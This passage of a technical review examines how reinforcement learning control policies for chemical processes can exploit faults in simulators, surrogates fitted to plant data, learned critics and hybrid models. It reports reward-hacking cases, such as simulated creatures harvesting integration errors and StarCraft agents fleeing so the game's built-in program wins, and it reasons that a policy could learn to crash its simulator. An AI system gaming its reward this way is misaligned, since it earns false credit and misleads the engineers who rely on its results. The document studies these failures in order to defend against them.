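Programmers often force impossible values back into range, for example by setting a negative concentration to zero. This keeps the simulation running but can create material. Suppose A turns into B with a first-order rate constant of 1.5 per minute, the vessel holds 0.10 moles of A per litre, and the simulator takes an explicit step of one minute. The step removes 0.15 moles of A per litre and adds 0.15 moles of B. Setting the negative concentration of A to zero leaves 0.15 moles of B per litre, 50% more than the A could have produced. Since the reaction speeds up with temperature, a policy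 rewarded for producing B could increase the surplus by running the reactor hotter.

A temperature ceiling can be just as misleading. If the code caps the simulated temperature at 400 K, a thermal runaway looks like steady operation at 400 K, and a penalty proportional to the excess temperature stops growing once the temperature reaches the cap.

Other errors come from iteration. Simulators such as Aspen Plus typically calculate the steady state of a flowsheet, a set of connected process units. When part of a stream returns to an earlier unit, the software may guess the recycled stream, calculate the units in the loop, and repeat until the guess and the result agree to within a tolerance. Any remaining difference is material that the simulation has created or lost. With a tolerance of 0.1% and a recycle ten times as large as the feed, this error can reach 1% of the feed. A policy can enlarge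 the error by increasing the recycle, but it gains only where the error adds product.

If the iteration reaches its limit without converging, some software returns the last trial values, which may not satisfy the mass and energy balances. A training program that reads the product flow without checking the solver's status will still calculate a reward from these values.

Two systems that use language models to build flowsheets handle such faults differently. In *Context is all you need* (2026), the agent that runs the simulator cannot yet deal with a mass balance that does not close or an infeasible separation. *CRAFTS* (2026) optimizes only flowsheets that have passed checks on their structure, specifications and numerical solution. A program that trains a control policy could likewise withhold reward until such checks succeed.

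### A missing liquid layer

Even a fully converged calculation can give the wrong answer. A flash calculation determines how a mixture divides into vapour and liquid at a given temperature and pressure, and a simulator may perform thousands of them. The calculation looks for a division in which each component has the same fugacity, a measure of its tendency to escape, in every phase. Several divisions can meet this condition, but only the one with the lowest Gibbs energy is stable. A phase-stability test therefore asks whether a mixture of composition $z$ could lower its energy by forming a little of some other phase with composition $w$. It could if, for any $w$,

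$$\sum_i w_i\,\big[\mu_i(w) - \mu_i(z)\big] < 0$$

where $\mu_i$ is the chemical potential of component $i$. Software that skips this test to save time, or tries too few compositions, can miss a phase.

A simulator can predict too much vapour if it does not test whether a liquid will split into two phases. For example, a simple model of two liquids that mix poorly sets $\ln\gamma_1 = A x_2^2$ and $\ln\gamma_2 = A x_1^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the mole fractions and the activity coefficient $\gamma$ is the factor by which a component escapes more readily than from an ideal mixture. If each liquid has a vapour pressure of 1 bar on its own, an equimolar mixture with $A = 3$ and a single liquid phase has a total vapour pressure of 2.12 bar. The liquid actually separates into two layers, each 93% pure, and the vapour pressure is only 1.89 bar. At a vessel pressure of 2 bar, a simulator without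 a stability test would show the whole mixture boiling off, while the real mixture stayed liquid. If vapour is the product, a policy can exploit this error for a false gain at any vessel pressure between 1.89 and 2.12 bar.

When a simulator's equations have several solutions, the one it returns can depend on its starting guess. Simulators often start from the previous solution to save time, so a policy might reach a favourable false solution by taking its actions in a particular order. But multiple solutions are not always a fault, since the cooled reactor really has more than one steady state at the same coolant temperature.

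### Property models outside their range

The activity coefficients come from models fitted to measurements over a range of temperature, pressure and composition. The models still return values outside that range, but those values may be inaccurate. Errors can have large consequences near an azeotrope, a mixture whose vapour has the same composition as the liquid. Ordinary distillation at a fixed pressure cannot purify a mixture past that composition.

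Suppose component 1 has a vapour pressure 1.2 times that of component 2. In the model above, the ratio that determines how easily the two separate is

$$\alpha = 1.2\; e^{A(1-2x_1)}$$

and an azeotrope forms where $\alpha = 1$. With $A = 0.22$, this happens when the mixture is 91.4% component 1, so a product of 95% is out of reach. With $A = 0.17$, $\alpha$ stays above 1 at every composition, and a tall enough column can reach 95% or more. The two values of $A$ change the activity coefficient of a trace component by only 5%. If the product sells only above 95% purity, that 5% error makes the difference between full revenue and none.

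An azeotrope that exists only in the model usually does less harm than a real one the model misses, because the policy just avoids a separation that would have worked. It can still produce a false gain in pressure-swing distillation, which separates an azeotropic mixture by running two columns at different pressures. If the model overestimates how much the azeotrope's composition shifts with pressure, it underestimates the cost of the separation.

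Wrong enthalpies distort the calculated energy use. A polynomial for heat capacity can bend sharply outside the temperature range used to fit it, so that heating a stream appears to need almost no energy. Heat can also appear between two units that use different property models. Warming 10 kg of water per second by 50 K takes about 2,100 kW. If the next unit's model assigns that stream 2% more heat, the flowsheet gains 42 kW that no unit supplied, and a policy can double this gain by doubling the flow.

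Many studies use even simpler property and unit models. *Deep reinforcement learning for process design* (Gao and Schweidtmann, 2023) tabulates 17 studies that use reinforcement learning to design processes. Eleven use short-cut models, which are fast but can be inaccurate, and six use more rigorous simulators. One of the eleven, *Flowsheet synthesis through hierarchical reinforcement learning and graph neural networks* (Stops, Leenhouts and colleagues, 2022), uses simple Python functions to simulate a process that includes an azeotropic separation.

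### Ten thousand distillation designs

van Kalmthout, Midgley and Franke (2022), in *Synthesis of Separation Processes with Reinforcement Learning*, give unusually detailed figures on how a commercial simulator behaves during training. Their agent designed a sequence of distillation columns in Aspen Plus to split 12,400 kmol per hour of mixed hydrocarbons into separate products. For each column it chose the number of stages, the feed stage, the condenser pressure, and two ratios that set how much liquid and vapour return to the column. A product earned revenue only if its purity reached 95%, so the reward had the same kind of cliff as the purity example in the previous section.

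In the standard setting, the agent completed 10,151 episodes in 193 hours. Only 0.01% of the Aspen runs ended in a convergence error, but 23.8% converged with warnings. In another setting, with four learning updates per episode, 0.03% failed to converge and 35.4% converged with warnings. The researchers take the low error rate as a sign that the agent almost always chose actions for which Aspen could solve the flowsheet. They do not report what the warnings were about or whether runs with warnings earned more than runs without them, so we cannot tell from these figures whether any of the profit was false.

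The study covers plant design rather than control, and it does not report exploitation. The agent's best design made a profit of 1,311 million euros a year, compared with 1,445 million for the engineers' base case, which had four columns in series and was optimized with Aspen's own tools. A large false gain from a simulator fault would probably have lifted the agent's profit above the base case, but the total could still include a small one.

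The researchers did guard against some nonsensical results by subtracting 5 million euros from the reward if a condenser appeared to add heat, if a reboiler appeared to remove it, or if a reboiler was hotter than the steam that heats it. The cost formula makes a condenser's area proportional to the heat it removes, so a condenser that added heat would have a negative area. Without a safeguard, the formula could then count the equipment as income or fail to give a ​result. Whether the penalty is large enough to discourage such a design depends on the revenue at stake, because the reward formula subtracts the penalty from the revenue instead of cancelling the revenue. The best design earned well over a billion euros.

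### What a fixed penalty teaches an agent

Van Kalmthout and colleagues subtracted 10 million euros for a flowsheet error. In *Transfer learning for process design with reinforcement learning*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2023) used an agent that assembled a methyl acetate process from reactors, columns, heat exchangers and recycles in DWSIM, an open-source simulator. An unfinished flowsheet that converged earned zero, and a failed simulation ended the episode with the same penalty of 10 million.

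A fixed penalty does not show how close a design came to working, because a column that narrowly misses convergence scores the same as an absurd one. This may have contributed to the slow start in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the agent produced mostly infeasible, overlong flowsheets for the first 3,500 episodes and struggled to learn from the failures. They attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the design space. An agent that had first trained for 10,000 episodes on a short-cut simulator, which took only two hours, achieved mostly positive scores from the start.

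The penalty also steers the agent towards whatever the solver can solve, which is not the same as what a plant can do. As *Process flowsheet optimization with surrogate and implicit formulations of a Gibbs reactor* (2023) explains, a good starting guess largely determines how easily the calculation converges. A workable design can therefore fail. Suppose one design reliably earns 40, while a better one earns 50 but fails to converge with probability $p$ and then earns $-10$. The agent will prefer the better design only if

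$$50\,(1-p) - 10\,p > 40$$

that is, if it fails less than one time in six. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit drops to about one time in a hundred. Designs close to physical limits are often the hardest to solve, so a large penalty can keep the agent away from good operating points for purely numerical reasons.

A small failure penalty causes a more serious problem when ordinary rewards are negative, as they are for the reactor, where every deviation from the target reduces the reward. Suppose a disturbance has pushed the process off target and each remaining step will give a reward of −1. With 25 steps left, continuing gives a total of −25, but a failure that ends the episode gives only −10. The policy can thus learn to crash the simulator. On the plant, the same actions might drive the reactor to an extreme temperature instead of ending the episode. To remove the incentive, the penalty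 must be larger than the most reward the policy could lose over the rest of the episode, and this makes the policy more likely to avoid difficult but workable conditions.

Changes to the other rewards can also shift this balance. Stops and colleagues divided negative cash flows by ten to encourage exploration, and Gao and colleagues also divide negative rewards by ten. If the reduction applies only to completed flowsheets, one that loses 50 million euros scores minus 5 million, which is better than the minus 10 million for a failed simulation.

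### Exploits in physics simulators

No one appears to have published a case of a policy exploiting a solver fault or a property-model error in a process simulator. The argument that it can happen is based on the mechanisms above and on an analogy with physics simulators, where researchers have documented many similar exploits.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms breed the highest-scoring candidates instead of training a policy, but they also optimize a simulated score. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that used the explicit Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movements but accumulated errors during fast ones. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and gained enough energy from these errors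 to swim at unrealistic speeds. The same method allows the simulated vessel to cool below the temperature of its coolant.

A later group, led by Nick Cheney, evolved soft robots in a simulator that set its time step automatically. It took longer steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the longer steps let their undersides sink into the ground before the software detected the contact. The software then pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes moved them across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers had to increase the damping, set a minimum robot size and change the step calculation. A policy could exploit a process simulator with automatic step control in a similar way, because its actions can also influence the step length.

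Numerical overflow can have an effect similar to clipping a value, as in Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment, which evolved controllers to brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Controllers with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed to zero, which the scoring program treated as the gentlest possible landing.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results from reinforcement learning. In one case, agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let them apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them out through the wall. In another case, agents learning to fight in the game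 StarCraft II instead ran out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in program took over and won battles for them. A policy could likewise learn to leave its permitted range in a training simulator with a conventional backup controller, if the policy is credited with the reward the backup earns.

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner in MuJoCo that is rewarded for forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) automatically tuned the settings of an existing learning algorithm. The tuned versions outperformed settings chosen by human experts, until some of the evaluations caused a numerical overflow in the simulator. In a companion article, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021)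 explain that the runner had learned to chain cartwheels together, building up so much speed that MuJoCo warned of an unstable simulation. Because the runner was already cartwheeling before the numerical failure, this case is less clearly an exploit of a solver fault than that of Sims's creatures. It suggests that a simulator that works with one generation of controllers may fail with a better-tuned one.

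The closest parallel to a faulty property model comes from William Punch, who worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search used the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. Like a heat-capacity polynomial outside its temperature range, the model was unreliable for arrangements its makers had not considered.

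DeepMind researchers argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a failure of abstraction, not the software bug. This also applies when a model omits an azeotrope, because the code may have no bugs and only the assumption that the model holds needs correcting.

A plant controller has fewer faults within reach than a virtual creature, because it usually adjusts a few valves within fixed ranges, while the creature can change its whole body or move every joint. Still, the lack of published process cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. Lehman and colleagues found that researchers mostly treated exploits as obstacles, fixed them and passed the stories on by word of mouth. Few process policies ever reach a plant, where a false gain would show up as a loss. Process exploits are also harder to spot than a simulated cheetah cartwheeling instead of running, because a reactor that gains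 2% from inconsistent enthalpies produces ordinary-looking temperature curves.

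## What goes wrong when the model or the critic is learned from plant records?

Many plants have no detailed simulator, but most have years of stored measurements. An engineer can fit a surrogate model to these records and train a policy in it. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns a policy from the records alone, often without any model of the plant. It usually relies on a critic, which estimates the future return of each action. Real measurements are free of the solver errors described in the previous section, but they only show what happened under the actions that operators and existing controllers chose. A new policy has to choose different actions to do better than they did.

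### Narrow operating ranges

Continuous plants are designed to run at steady state, so years of measurements may describe the same few conditions. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide by refinery and university engineers, repeats a 1996 description of such data as "data-rich but information-poor". It advises removing long steady periods from the data used to model how a process responds to change, because they contribute nothing to such a model.

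*A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes an oil well that uses injected gas to lift the oil. The engineers had to model the pressure at the bottom of the well from historical data, without special tests. They modelled the well's response to changes using data from pressures of roughly 75 to 80 kgf/cm². The model matched the well's steady behaviour in that range, but the well behaved quite differently at other pressures. Adding steady-state averages from many other operating points corrected the model's steady behaviour over a wider range, but its response to changes was still based on the original narrow range.

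The best operating conditions may lie outside the plant's records. In *Control of A Polyol Process Using Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Rendall and colleagues trained a policy on a detailed simulation of an industrial batch process. Within the existing limits on feed rates and temperature, the policy found nearly the same recipe the plant already used. When the researchers raised those limits, it found a batch that was 18% shorter, mainly by feeding the reactants faster. A surrogate fitted to the plant's records could have predicted this saving only by extrapolating. Experiments on the plant can only partly fill such gaps because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Batch Optimization* (2021) notes, quality requirements often limit the conditions that engineers can try.

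### Records made under feedback

Existing controllers also distort the records by reacting to the plant. Siang and colleagues give the example of a distillation column, where increasing the reflux, the liquid returned to the top of the column, makes the product purer. But the operators and the controller increased the reflux whenever purity fell, so the records showed high reflux together with low purity.

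The reversal can be complete. Let $p$ and $r$ be the deviations of purity and reflux from their usual values, and $d$ a disturbance such as a change in the feed. Suppose the column and its controller follow

$$p = 0.5\,r + d, \qquad r = -4\,p$$

Every record then satisfies $p = -r/4$. A surrogate that predicts purity from reflux would have a slope of −0.25, whereas the column's true slope is +0.5. It would still fit new records perfectly as long as the same controller ran the column. A policy trained on this surrogate would learn to cut the reflux, which gives a purer product and a lower steam bill in the surrogate but would reduce purity on the real column.

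*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) notes that engineers may be able to determine a parameter uniquely from tests on an uncontrolled process, but not from data recorded under feedback. In the column example, varying the controller's target solves the problem. If the target for $p$ is $s$ instead of zero, the controller sets $r = 4(s-p)$, and raising $s$ by 1 raises the reflux by 4/3 and the purity by 2/3. Dividing the change in purity by the change in reflux gives 0.5, the true slope. *A Learning-based Model Predictive Control Scheme with Application to Temperature Control Units* (2024) describes collecting data on a real plant while a simple controller keeps it safe, and notes that such data are informative if the target varies enough. In routine operation, though, a target may stay the same for weeks.

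Controllers can also make several inputs move together. Suppose two flows always rise and fall by the same amount. The first raises the output by 3 per unit and the second lowers it by 2, so the records show only the net effect of +1. A surrogate that assigns an effect of +0.5 to each flow fits them perfectly. If a policy then raises the second flow alone by one unit, the surrogate predicts that the output will rise by 0.5, but it falls by 2. Siang and colleagues point out that a model rarely needs both of two redundant temperature sensors, but leaving out one input doesn't solve the problem when a policy can move both.

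### Missing failures and drifting sensors

Plant records contain few failures, and engineers may remove even those when they clean the data. Siang and colleagues advise discarding values outside the normal operating range when building a soft sensor, a model that estimates product quality from other measurements. They warn that a crude filter for shutdown periods can also delete real upsets. This may do little harm to a soft sensor meant for normal operation, but a model used to train a policy loses the examples from which the policy would learn what to avoid.

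Sensor readings drift as pressure taps clog and laboratory instruments lose calibration, and feedback control can hide the drift. Suppose a reactor thermometer gradually comes to read 2 K low. The controller holds the reading at 396 K, so the vessel warms to 398 K while the records show a constant temperature. If the warmer vessel converts more of its feed, a surrogate trained on those records will associate the improvement with something else that changed over the same months, perhaps a higher feed rate. A policy could then raise the feed rate to obtain a gain that came from the higher temperature.

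### Why a small test error is not enough

Engineers usually judge a surrogate by its error on held-out records. If they pick these records at random, the test is especially easy, because each one has nearly identical neighbours in the training data. Testing on later months is stricter. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026), which fits simulators to records from two full-scale Danish treatment plants, splits its data by time. Later records can expose drift, but the reflux surrogate would still pass if the same controllers chose the actions in those records.

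*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) adds constraints that keep an optimizer inside the region covered by the data. The simplest region is the convex hull, which contains all the data points and every point on a straight line between them. But if a plant makes one grade at 340 K and another at 360 K, the hull includes 350 K, where the plant has never run. The method therefore first checks the data for holes and separate clusters. If it finds any, it fits a one-class classifier, which learns the outline of the data. Otherwise, it uses the hull. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) also lists a softer option, a penalty based on distance from the training data.

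These limits guard against extrapolation, but not against a wrong slope within the data. The policy in the distillation example could do harm while keeping reflux within its recorded range.

### Collecting data with trained agents

An engineer who wants a fast surrogate of a slow simulator can choose which data to collect. Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli (2025), in *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning*, compared spreading sample points across the whole range of every variable with recording the paths taken by agents. The agents were a random one, an expert trained for the task, and an explorer trained to visit as wide a variety of states as possible. The tests used four standard tasks from outside the process industries: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and moving a two-legged and a four-legged simulated runner.

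The researchers scored each surrogate by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. Averaged over all the test sets, a surrogate trained on data from all three agents scored 0.57 on the four-legged runner and 0.55 on the two-legged one, while every surrogate trained on evenly spread samples scored below −1. Leaving out the explorer's data lowered the scores to 0.43 and 0.41. On the simpler tasks, evenly spread samples gave higher scores, 0.98 against 0.85 for the pole and 0.9995 against 0.9987 for the car.

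The evidence supports a narrower claim than Cestero and colleagues' conclusion that their approach improves on the state of the art. The test sets included paths from the same agents that had supplied the training data, which favours the surrogates trained on those paths. For the runners, the evenly spread samples ranged from −10 to 10 in each state variable, so many probably described states a runner can hardly reach. The surrogates trained on agents' paths also predicted poorly over the whole space. Above all, the scores measure predictions only one step ahead, and the researchers warn that errors may build up until the predictions become noise after a few steps. They did not train a policy in any of the surrogates, so the study does not test whether better coverage reduces exploitation.

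The expert's data are the closest to ordinary plant records. On the pole task, the surrogate trained on them scored 0.40, compared with 0.75 for the one trained on random actions, probably because a good controller hardly lets the pole move, so its data cover few states. A plant could not safely use an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states to collect the missing data, because the agent would drive the process towards its limits.

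### How a critic inflates its estimates

Offline reinforcement learning without a surrogate has the same weakness in its critic. In standard Q-learning, training moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each recorded state $s$ and action $a$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ the state that followed. The maximum covers every possible next action $a'$, including those that nobody ever tried in that state. For these, the critic can only extrapolate, and the maximum picks out actions whose value it overestimates.

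Suppose every step earns 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so every action is worth 10. If the critic's errors on ten untried actions are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the largest error averages about 1.5. The target is then about 11.4 instead of 10. The next round of training starts from these inflated values. If each round adds errors of the same size, the excess grows from 1.4 to 2.6 and eventually approaches 14, so the critic would put the value at nearly 24.

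If the policy could try the overrated actions, their lower rewards would soon correct the estimate, but offline training doesn't allow this. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) explain that the usual ways of stabilizing training, including using vast amounts of data, reduce this overestimation only slightly.

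Implicit Q-learning, a widely used offline method, avoids the problem by never evaluating untried actions. It replaces the maximum with a second function, $V(s)$, fitted to the critic's values for recorded actions. Durkin and colleagues weight errors in this fit nine times as heavily when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, so $V$ ends up near the value of the better actions recorded in similar states. The policy then imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose critic values are above $V$.

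### Correcting actions with a convex cost

Durkin and colleagues tested this method on a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in an exothermic reaction. They recorded 100 runs of conventional feedback controllers with random settings for each of three tasks: a start-up and two changes of product grade. On a scale where the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best 100, the recorded runs averaged 44.5. A policy that imitated the recorded actions averaged 39.5, and implicit Q-learning averaged 92.0.

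The researchers then added a correction at every step. A neural network $\hat c(s,a)$ predicts a cost, the combined deviation of polymer concentration and temperature from their targets, and the controller moves the proposed action a little way downhill:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \eta\,\nabla_a \hat c(s,a)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the move. The network's structure makes the cost convex in the action, so the correction cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The correction raised the imitating policy's average to 71.3, but implicit Q-learning's only to 92.3. On the start-up, implicit Q-learning's average fell from 98.6 to 96.7, while its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

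The researchers also tried predicting the cost with an ordinary network instead of the convex one. Its predictions were more accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 against 0.73, but it controlled the reactor less reliably. The two networks often differed on whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. The ordinary network may have predicted the cost mostly from the reactor's state, which would give a good test score without a reliable estimate of how the action affects the cost.

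The corrected action stays near the data only because the underlying policy imitates recorded actions and each move is small. The correction does not measure distance from the data, and a convex cost can still have its lowest point at an unsafe action. The method also reduces prediction accuracy, and it needs careful tuning because large moves cause overshoot and can make the reactor unstable.

### HOFLON

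Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, remove the inflated target altogether. Their critic learns the discounted return that actually followed each recorded action. It therefore estimates the value of taking an action once and then continuing with the old way of operating. There is no policy network. At each step, a numerical search looks for the action that maximizes

$$\hat Q(s,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s,a) - \lambda_2\,\|a-a_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

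The search could still exploit errors in the critic $\hat Q$, so the term $\phi$ penalizes unfamiliar combinations of state and action. $\phi$ is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on recorded combinations, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. The last term discourages abrupt changes from the previous action.

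In 100 simulated start-ups of nearly the same polymerization reactor, HOFLON achieved an average return of 13,044, compared with 10,583 for implicit Q-learning and 10,135 for the recorded runs. These results may overstate HOFLON's advantage over implicit Q-learning, which came close to the best recorded start-up in the convex-correction study, though the two studies used different rewards and different kinds of regression model.

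The second test was a simulated paper machine changing from a light grade of paper to a heavy one. HOFLON controlled ash and moisture better than the recorded runs and implicit Q-learning did, but it controlled the paper's weight slightly worse. For both comparison methods, the published table repeats the returns from the reactor test, so only the tracking errors are usable for the paper machine.

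HOFLON requires a separately trained autoencoder and manually tuned weights. On the reactor, the search took about a quarter of a second per step, which is negligible when the controller acts every 30 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty reduces but does not remove the risk of exploiting the critic's errors.

### A critic with an uncertainty estimate

In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) returned to the HOFLON reactor to test how much the autoencoder contributes. In all 100 recorded start-ups, the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, less than 4% of the 280 to 400 K range available to the new controller. The researchers ran each version 15 times, once with each combination of five trained critics and three sequences of measurement noise, and counted a return below 6,000 as a failure.

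They also replaced both the critic and the autoencoder with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation is generally larger away from the data. To keep the calculation manageable, they used a sparse version that summarizes about 20,000 records with 500 representative points. The controller maximizes $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, again with a small penalty on abrupt changes. A larger $\kappa$ makes it more cautious. The two Gaussian processes in the table differ mainly in the assumed smoothness of the return.

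| Critic | Protection against unfamiliar actions | Failed runs | Lowest return | Highest temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOFLON's decision trees | none | 4 of 15 | −2,782 | 374.7 |
| HOFLON's decision trees | autoencoder, published weight | 0 of 15 | 12,411 | 363.6 |
| HOFLON's decision trees | autoencoder, weight × 10,000 | 0 of 15 | 13,013 | 356.8 |
| Gaussian process, Matérn | none ($\kappa = 0$) | 13 of 15 | −261,752 | 567.7 |
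| Gaussian process, Matérn | $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,398 | 355.7 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | none ($\kappa = 0$) | 15 of 15 | 3,703 | 359.6 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,327 | 355.8 |

The autoencoder prevented failures, but not quite in the way its designers had described. In a typical start-up state, its penalty varied by only 0.024 across all possible actions, while the critic's estimate varied by 247, so the penalty could rarely outweigh the estimate. It mattered mainly when the critic's estimates for several actions were almost equal, which is common with decision trees because their predictions are constant over ranges of actions.

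The Matérn critic shows that a critic can test well and still mislead the controller. On held-out recorded runs, its $R^2$ was 0.978, and its 95% prediction intervals contained 94% of the actual returns. But when the controller ignored the critic's uncertainty, it typically raised the coolant to the 400 K maximum after about 10 hours, and the reactor ran away to more than 550 K. Far from the data, this critic predicts the average return in its training records. When the reactor is doing poorly, that average can be higher than the return it predicts for any familiar action.

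With a mild penalty of $\kappa = 0.5$, none of the 15 runs with the Matérn critics failed. The squared-exponential critics had almost the same test score, 0.979, but needed $\kappa = 3$ to keep the reactor near recorded conditions. Even then, the temperature settled 2 K above its target. The two versions also used different methods to choose the representative points during training, so the smoothness assumption may not explain the whole difference.

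For a single action chosen in advance, a well-calibrated Gaussian process with $\kappa = 3$ would give a 99.87% probability that the true expected return exceeds the cautious estimate. But the controller compares several hundred actions and takes the one that looks best, so the selection effect from the hundred recipes applies too. As later sections explain, an ensemble's disagreement can replace $\sigma$, and a similar penalty can be applied to a surrogate's predictions instead of a critic's.

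The Matérn version with $\kappa = 3$ leaves small steady errors of 0.41 kg/m³ in polymer concentration and 0.20 K in temperature, partly because the critic no longer receives the accumulated error that conventional controllers use to remove such offsets. Chan and colleagues chose $\kappa = 3$ using the same noise sequences they used for their reported results. They ran every test in a simulator with fixed plant parameters and the same starting state, so the study does not show whether the penalty still works after the cooling jacket fouls or the feed changes.

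## Do hybrid physical and data-driven models make safer training environments?

The surrogate that learned the wrong effect of reflux was trained only on records, although any engineer could have supplied the right sign. A hybrid model keeps the equations that engineers trust and learns only the rest. Sharma and Liu (2021), in *A Hybrid Science-Guided Machine Learning Approach for Modeling Chemical Processes*, trace the idea to Psichogios and Ungar, who in the early 1990s put a neural network inside a physical model of a fed-batch bioreactor, a vessel that receives nutrients throughout a run. Their hybrid extrapolated better than a purely learned model and needed fewer examples. Whether a hybrid also gives a policy fewer errors to exploit depends on where in the model the learned part is.

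### A learned rate inside the balances

In a serial hybrid, the learned part supplies an input to the physical equations. For the running reactor, a neural network $N_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ can supply the reaction rate:

$$v_\theta = C_A\, e^{N_\theta(C_A,\,T)}$$

$$\frac{dC_A}{dt} = \frac{q\,(C_{A,f}-C_A)}{V} - v_\theta, \qquad \frac{dC_B}{dt} = -\frac{q\,C_B}{V} + v_\theta$$

Adding the two concentration equations cancels the rate. Whatever the network predicts, forming one mole of B uses up one mole of A, and the total concentration of A and B settles at the feed concentration. The reactor's temperature equation keeps its earlier form, with $v_\theta$ in place of $v$, so the simulated reaction cannot release heat without consuming A. The factor $C_A$ stops the reaction when no A is left.

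The coolant temperature appears only in a physical term of the hybrid model, so colder coolant always cools the simulated vessel, even when the model is trained on data recorded under feedback control.

But the balances do not determine how fast the reaction runs or how far it can go. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), a study of when reinforcement learning is worth trying, uses a reactor in which A reversibly turns into B. The controller's model overestimates the forward rate constant by 10% and underestimates the reverse one by 5%. It conserves mass exactly but overstates the equilibrium ratio of B to A by 16%. A policy trained on this model to produce B would therefore be rewarded for product that thermodynamics does not allow.

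### A learned correction added to the output

In a parallel hybrid, the physical model makes a complete prediction and the learned part corrects it. If $x$ contains the concentrations and temperature, $u$ is the coolant setting and $f$ is one step of the physical simulator, then

$$\hat x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t) + g_\theta(x_t,u_t)$$

Engineers train $g_\theta$ on the differences between the recorded states and the simulator's predictions. This form of correction can violate the balances again. If it lowers $C_A$ by 0.02 moles per litre and raises $C_B$ by 0.03, the simulation creates 0.01 moles of material per litre in one 25-second step. Training could steer a policy rewarded for B toward the states where this surplus is largest.

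Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, write that hybrid models keep predictions within the system's physical constraints. But their general equation adds a learned function to the physical rate of change, and the sum satisfies the mass and energy balances only if the learned function does. To satisfy them in the reactor model, an engineer could have the network predict a single number $\xi$, then subtract it from $C_A$, add it to $C_B$, and raise the temperature by the amount that the corresponding heat of reaction would produce.

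That restriction is a drawback when the physical equations are incomplete. Suppose a side reaction releases extra heat. A free correction can add the missing heat, but the serial hybrid can do so only by overpredicting how much A is consumed. Lawrence and colleagues therefore expect no advantage from a serial hybrid over a purely physical model when the physical part's structure is wrong. A parallel hybrid can be much more accurate in that case, but it may be no better than the physical model alone when conditions differ drastically from the training data.

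Sharma and Liu describe a parallel hybrid model of a batch polymerization reactor. The physical model left out the gel effect, in which the thickening mixture changes the course of the reaction, and three neural networks learned the resulting errors. A 2025 study, *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture*, uses a similar correction for equipment on ships and reports that the correction cannot eliminate all modelling error.

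### A fouled coil and a rate that is too fast

A serial hybrid can also learn a wrong reaction rate because the physics around it is wrong. The reactor with the fouled coil needs coolant at 297.7 K to stay at 325.3 K, but the hybrid still uses the clean coil's $UA$. On the plant, the coolant removes enough heat that it alone would lower the temperature by 52.0 K per minute, but the hybrid calculates 57.7 K per minute. Since the recorded temperature is steady, the network can fit it only by overestimating the heating from the reaction, at 33.0 K per minute instead of 27.3.

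The balances link this extra heat to extra conversion. In the hybrid, 0.842 moles of A per litre remain, while the real vessel contains 0.870. If the network's output depends only on temperature, the learned rate constant is 25% too high. An engineer with only temperature records will see a perfect fit.

Suppose the policy also sets the feed flow, with enough cooling to keep the vessel at 325.3 K, and the product is saleable if it contains at most 0.87 moles of A per litre. At the original flow, the plant just meets this limit, but the hybrid predicts 0.842. Training therefore raises the flow by about 25%, until the simulated concentration reaches the limit. On the plant, the higher flow leaves 0.893 moles of A per litre, and none of the product is saleable. Mass is conserved in both cases, with 0.87 moles of A and 0.13 of B per litre in the hybrid, and 0.893 and 0.107 on the plant.

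Concentration measurements would reveal this error, because no single reaction rate can match both the real conversion and the heat the hybrid model requires. An unconstrained correction added to the physical model's outputs could fit both measurements and hide the fouling.

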